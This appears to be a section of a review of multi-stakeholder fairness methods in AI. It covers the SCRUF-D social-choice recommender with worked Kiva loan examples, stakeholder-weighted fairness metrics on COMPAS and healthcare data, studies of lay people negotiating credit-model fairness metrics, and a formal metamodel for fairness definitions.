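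Burke and colleagues propose treating each fairness claim as a voter with preferences over the possible results. As a simple illustration, they suggest picking one claim at random to order each list. With three claims, each would decide about a third of the lists. Each claim would take a turn as dictator, a role that Arrow's theorem excludes as a permanent arrangement, and the system would be fair only on average over many lists.

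They expect little strategic voting, because the claims come from deliberation within one organisation and should all be part of its mission. This is plausible for Kiva's own staff, but less so for the local organisations, which compete for the same lenders and would gain from a strongly worded claim.

### Giving each claim an agent

Burke, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation*, turned the idea into a mechanism with two stages. Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, developed it into an architecture called SCRUF-D, short for Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic. Each fairness claim gets its own software agent. *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations* (2026) warns readers not to confuse these agents with language models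 that browse the web. A SCRUF-D agent consists of three functions:

- a fairness measure, m, from 0 to 1, for how well recent lists have treated the claim,
- a compatibility measure, c, from 0 to 1, for how well the claim suits the current user,
- a preference function, which scores the items that the system might recommend.

The first stage decides which agents take part in the current list. It can admit only the agent with the lowest m. It can instead hold a lottery in which an agent's chance is proportional to (1 − m) × c, so that badly treated claims are likely to come up when a receptive user arrives. Or it can admit all the agents and weight them in the same proportions. The table shows this calculation for a Kiva lender who has often funded loans in new places.

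| Claim | m | c | (1 − m) × c | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected regions | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 80% |
| Equal rates for local organisations | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Strong business plans | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

The second stage combines the agents' preferences with the recommender's predictions of what the lender will like. Suppose the recommender has a weight of 0.6 and the fairness agents share the other 0.4, with 0.32 for the regional claim and 0.08 for the organisations' claim. Each agent gives a score of 0.5 to the loans it favours and 0 to the rest. The simplest method adds the weighted scores.

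| Loan | Predicted interest | Neglected region | Underfunded organisation | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | No | No | 0.54 |
| B | 0.8 | No | No | 0.48 |
| C | 0.7 | Yes | No | 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58 |
| D | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.50 |

If the page has room for two loans, the lender sees C and then A, instead of A and B. This raises the regional claim's fairness measure. If nothing else changes, the claim's share of the fairness weight will have dropped from 80 to 67 percent by the time the measure reaches 0.7.

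### The same preferences under different voting rules

SCRUF-D can also use voting rules based only on the order in which each agent ranks the items. The Borda rule gives an item one point for every item ranked below it, and tied items share their points. The Copeland rule compares items two at a time and ranks them by how many of these comparisons they win. With the same weights as before, the rules produce different pages.

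| Method | First loan | Second loan |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | A | B |
| Adding scores | C | A |
| Borda | A | C |
| Copeland | A | B |

Under Copeland, the fairness agents have no effect. The recommender has 60 percent of the votes, so it decides every contest between two loans, however badly the system has treated the regional claim. The other two methods let a strong preference on one side outweigh a weak one on the other. A designer who sets the recommender's weight without considering the voting rule could therefore accidentally prevent all the fairness claims from affecting the results.

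*Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) compared social choice mechanisms on real and synthetic data and found that different kinds of mechanism led to different but consistent trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness*, Aird, S̆tefancová and colleagues (2024) combined agents that define fairness differently, and the approach worked on more than one data set.

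To compare mechanisms, the researchers need a single score for how well each one treats all the claims, and calculating that score also requires a rule for combining them. Aird and colleagues use the L½ norm, which adds the square roots of the agents' fairness scores and squares the total. Two claims with scores of 0.5 each get 2.0, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 get only 1.6, although the average is the same. The measure therefore favours mechanisms that treat the claims evenly. Someone who cared only about the average, or only about the regional claim, might choose a different mechanism based on the same experiments.

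A harder problem is that the first stage compares fairness measures across agents, though Burke and colleagues themselves say that we shouldn't assume all fairness concerns can be measured in the same way. Suppose 20 percent of recommended loans come from neglected regions. If the agent's target is 40 percent, m is 0.5 and the regional claim gets 77 percent of the fairness weight in the example above. If the target is 25 percent, m is 0.8 and the claim gets 57 percent. The share of loans is the same in both cases, so whoever sets the targets has considerable control over the weights.

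### Language models as voters or mediators

*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for language models. In its tourism example, separate agents represent travellers, businesses such as hotels, and third parties such as residents who want fewer tourists. Each agent submits a ranked list of destinations, with any reasons it has, and a voting rule combines the lists. The agents cannot see each other's policies, which should make strategic voting harder.

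Forster and colleagues are wary of letting the agents talk until they agree instead of voting. Discussions between language models are hard to audit, and the agent that speaks first or argues most fluently may dominate. Voting at least lets an outsider trace how much each party influenced the result. Forster and colleagues have not yet tested their proposed framework.

Forster and colleagues cite two studies that are relevant to the choice. Uchoa and colleagues (2026) compared mediation by a language model with a numerical voting method, and found that mediation can favour marginalised groups while voting tends to raise overall utility. They tested only one voting method, and the data set Forster and colleagues list for the study consists of invented people with generated preferences. Banerjee and colleagues combined negotiation with voting in a travel recommender, and found that the way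 they combined the agents' lists strongly affected how often the agents made things up and how stable the results were.

If the first result holds up, choosing between a mediator and a vote is partly a choice between helping the worst off and raising the total, and the parties may already disagree about that. The results a mediator tends to produce may also depend on which model is used. Groups of Chinese and US models favoured different principles of income distribution in the NormCoRe experiment, and a designer could easily pick a mediator without checking for this.

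### Weights instead of votes

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, let stakeholders put weights on eight metrics. All eight are ratios that compare predictions for a disadvantaged group with predictions for an advantaged one. A ratio of 1 means parity, and US employment guidelines treat 0.8 as a rough minimum. The metrics come from three choices:

- compare matched individuals, or compare group averages,
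- accept existing differences in merit or risk between the groups, or correct for them as products of injustice,
- look at everyone's predictions, or only at people who really belong to the category that the model predicts.

Training then minimises

prediction error − λ(w₁R₁ + … + w₈R₈),

where the R's are the eight ratios, the w's are the stakeholders' weights and λ sets the importance of fairness as a whole.

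In a case study with COMPAS data, Rahman and colleagues assigned fairness metrics to stakeholders. They assumed that public safety advocates want people who reoffend and have similar records to get similar predictions whatever their race, and that civil rights organisations want similar average predictions for each racial group. They state that they based these assignments on the literature, and they did not consult any such organisations.

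| Who sets the weights | Safety advocates' metric | Civil rights metric | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no fairness term) | About 0.70 to 0.73 | About 0.55 to 0.64 | 96.6% |
| Safety advocates alone | 0.83 | – | 94.3% |
| Civil rights organisations alone | – | 0.95 | 96.1% |
| 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for civil rights | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 each | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1 for safety, 0.9 for civil rights | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

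(The ranges in the first row cover all the metrics of the same general type.)

With equal weights, the civil rights organisations get nearly everything they could have had, while the safety advocates end up about where they would have been if nobody had tried to make the model fair. Even with nine-tenths of the weight, the safety advocates' metric stays below 0.8. A party that agreed to equal weights could reasonably feel cheated, and it could not have known the outcome without seeing the table. Weights are hard to bargain over because their effect depends on how easily each metric can be changed.

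The compromise worked better in the second case study, where the model predicts which patients will need at least ten medical visits in a year. With equal weights, the healthcare providers' metric is 0.81 and the public health officials' is 0.93, compared with 0.91 and 0.96 when each side chooses alone. Both equal-weight values are above the 0.8 threshold, so the compromise satisfies both parties' criteria if they accept that standard.

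The COMPAS accuracies are suspiciously high. Shah's classifiers got about 68 percent on COMPAS data, and predicting reoffending with 96 percent accuracy would be extraordinary. The most likely explanation is that the model's inputs contain some information about the outcome. Without that information, the trade-offs could look quite different.

### Three groups negotiate over a credit model

Researchers can also let people argue over which metrics to use instead of setting weights for them. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people with no background in AI how to judge the fairness of a model that rates loan applicants' credit as good or bad. In individual sessions, participants used an interactive tool that explained eight fairness metrics. They then chose their three favourites and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. The researchers next split them into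 three teams of six, mixing people with different views, and asked each team to make a choice that everyone could accept.

Three metrics were popular.

| Metric | What it requires | First choices |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates for groups with the same relevant features, such as savings or employment | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same result for an applicant if only their gender, age or foreign-worker status were different | 6 |
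| Consistency | Similar results for similar applicants | 5 |

Two participants tied counterfactual fairness and consistency for first place. No participant ranked demographic parity first, although researchers use it more than any other metric. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates overall.

The first team voted to eliminate metrics until it was split three to three between conditional parity and counterfactual fairness. It then agreed to check the model with conditional parity and use counterfactual fairness for complaints, so that an applicant who objected would be reassessed under a different standard. Members of the second team all explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. They tried to vote but failed because they would accept only a unanimous result, and they eventually adopted all three metrics, starting with conditional parity. The third team was missing one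 member, and two people dominated its debate. It chose the same two metrics as the first team, but in the opposite order.

All three teams compromised by combining metrics. This is a natural choice when nobody has to give anything up, but the teams did not have to build a model that passed both tests. In an individual session, one participant had noticed that changing an applicant's age in the tool hardly affected the prediction, yet younger and older applicants as groups got different results. Such a model could pass the counterfactual test and still fail a group test, so the order of the metrics matters. The first and third teams chose opposite orders.

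Luo and colleagues also calculated the result without discussion, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional parity gets 36 points, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Yet every team kept counterfactual fairness, and two of the three dropped consistency. In the first team, one participant argued against consistency because somebody would have to explain what makes two applicants similar. Adding up points would not have revealed that objection, which counts in favour of negotiation, but three teams are far too few to show that negotiation usually works this way.

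### How much people ask for

Negotiation over eight metrics may also understate how much people differ. In a later study, *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let participants choose which features of an applicant to protect, pick or invent a metric for each feature, and set a limit on unfairness for each feature-metric pair. The published analysis covers 26 people, who produced 128 such pairs.

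On average, participants wanted to protect six features. They most often chose gender, age and foreign-worker status, but 15 people also chose telephone registration, and only one of the 20 available features was chosen by nobody. Twenty people used different metrics for different features. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times and metrics they made up themselves, mostly combinations of existing ones, 28 times.

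Participants set strict limits. For the most common pairs, the average tolerance was about 3 to 6 percent, while AI developers commonly allow 10 percent and a US legal benchmark allows 20. Participants set each limit separately, so there may be no usable model that meets even one person's full list. Ten of the 26 changed their priorities during the session, so a system that treated their first answers as fixed preferences would have got many of them wrong. Nine said the metrics took a lot of time and effort to understand.

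The researchers recruited 30 people but left out four who understood the task differently. These four wanted the bank to judge applicants by their ability to repay, and they focused on which information the model should use rather than on how its results differed between groups. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how people assess results, but in a real decision about a credit model it would exclude a view that many banks and borrowers probably share.

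### Writing rival definitions in one language

Before people can negotiate over definitions of fairness, they have to know what each one means. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, offer a formal language for specifying these definitions. They call it a metamodel because each fairness model is an instance of it. A scenario consists of agents (those who may receive something), resources, and their attributes, such as how much an agent needs or how much a resource is worth. An outcome lists who receives what, and a fairness measure is any function that scores each outcome from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair).

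If r(a) is the total value that agent a receives and q(a) is what a needs, then

- equality requires r(a) to be the same for everyone,
- equity requires r(a) ≥ q(a) for everyone,
- strict equity requires r(a) = q(a) for everyone.

In one of their examples, six people apply for a subsidy. Two need 10 units, two need 20 and two need 30.

| Outcome | Total cost | Equality | Equity | Strict equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
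| Everyone gets 30 | 180 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone gets 20 | 120 | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone gets what they need | 120 | No | Yes | Yes |

The basic definitions don't include a budget, but equality and equity conflict when there are 120 units to allocate and not when there are 180. Mendez and Kampik also prove that any test of equality can be rewritten as a test of strict equity by setting everybody's need to whatever one arbitrary person received. An egalitarian and a defender of need can therefore describe their dispute as one about what people should count as needing. The proof doesn't resolve that dispute, and the needs it uses are made up to fit the outcome.

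The language allows a computer to check how definitions of fairness interact, without choosing between them. In another example, six people, A to F, apply for a loan. D, E and F belong to a protected group, and B, C, E and F have a trait that the lender considers essential. Group fairness requires equal approval rates inside and outside the protected group, and individual fairness requires the same answer for everyone with the same trait. The lender can decide the six applications in 64 ways. Twenty satisfy group fairness, and four of those also satisfy individual fairness, including the obvious one of approving B, C, E and F. But if F lacks the trait, the only ways to satisfy both are to approve everybody or nobody. Two people who disagree about these definitions would learn from this check whether their disagreement matters in the case at hand.

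Mendez and Kampik also provide Tiles, open-source software that builds a fairness definition from small blocks. For equality, for instance, the blocks list the agents, add up what each receives and check that the totals are equal. Breaking a definition into blocks should make mistakes easier to find. Their own COMPAS example contains a mistake, because it gives the highest score when false alarms are most strongly correlated with race, although a high score is supposed to mean that the outcome is fair. They have tried the method only on small examples and acknowledge that some people may find it hard to read.

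### Who gets an agent, a weight or a seat

A precise language for fairness helps only people whose definitions someone writes down in it. In SCRUF-D, the organisation that runs the system decides which fairness claims get agents. A Kiva entrepreneur has an agent only if Kiva thinks to create one, and Kiva also writes that agent's preferences. This control is easier to defend if Kiva publishes the list of agents and lets borrowers and local organisations challenge it.

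The number of agents matters as well as who they represent. If Kiva split the regional claim between one agent for Africa and one for Asia, each with the same fairness and compatibility measures as the original, the local organisations' share of the fairness weight would fall from 20 to 11 percent, although nobody's view of fairness had changed. If a randomly chosen claim decides each list, splitting one of three claims in two gives the two parts a combined chance of a half, up from a third. Merging claims has the opposite effect. If each of the 128 pairs in the credit study had an agent and they shared a weight of 0.4 equally, each would have about 0.003, so somebody would have to merge them and decide which differences to ignore.

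Having an agent doesn't guarantee that a claim will be satisfied, either. The first-stage weights depend only on how far each claim is from its target relative to the others. If all the claims fell equally far short, they would still share the same 0.4, and lenders' own interests would still get 0.6. The design stops the system from neglecting one claim for long while satisfying the rest, but every claim could remain unsatisfied indefinitely.

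In the COMPAS case study, the researchers named a third party, social workers who want equal access to support for people likely to reoffend. If the social workers alone chose, they could get 0.96 on their metric. The researchers gave that metric no weight in the compromise experiments and did not report its value, so the social workers could not tell from the results whether the other two parties' deal was acceptable to them. In the EARN teams, all the members were potential borrowers. Their agreements show that people in similar positions can settle on a set of metrics in an hour, but no regulator took part, and neither did a bank, which would have to pay for meeting those metrics.
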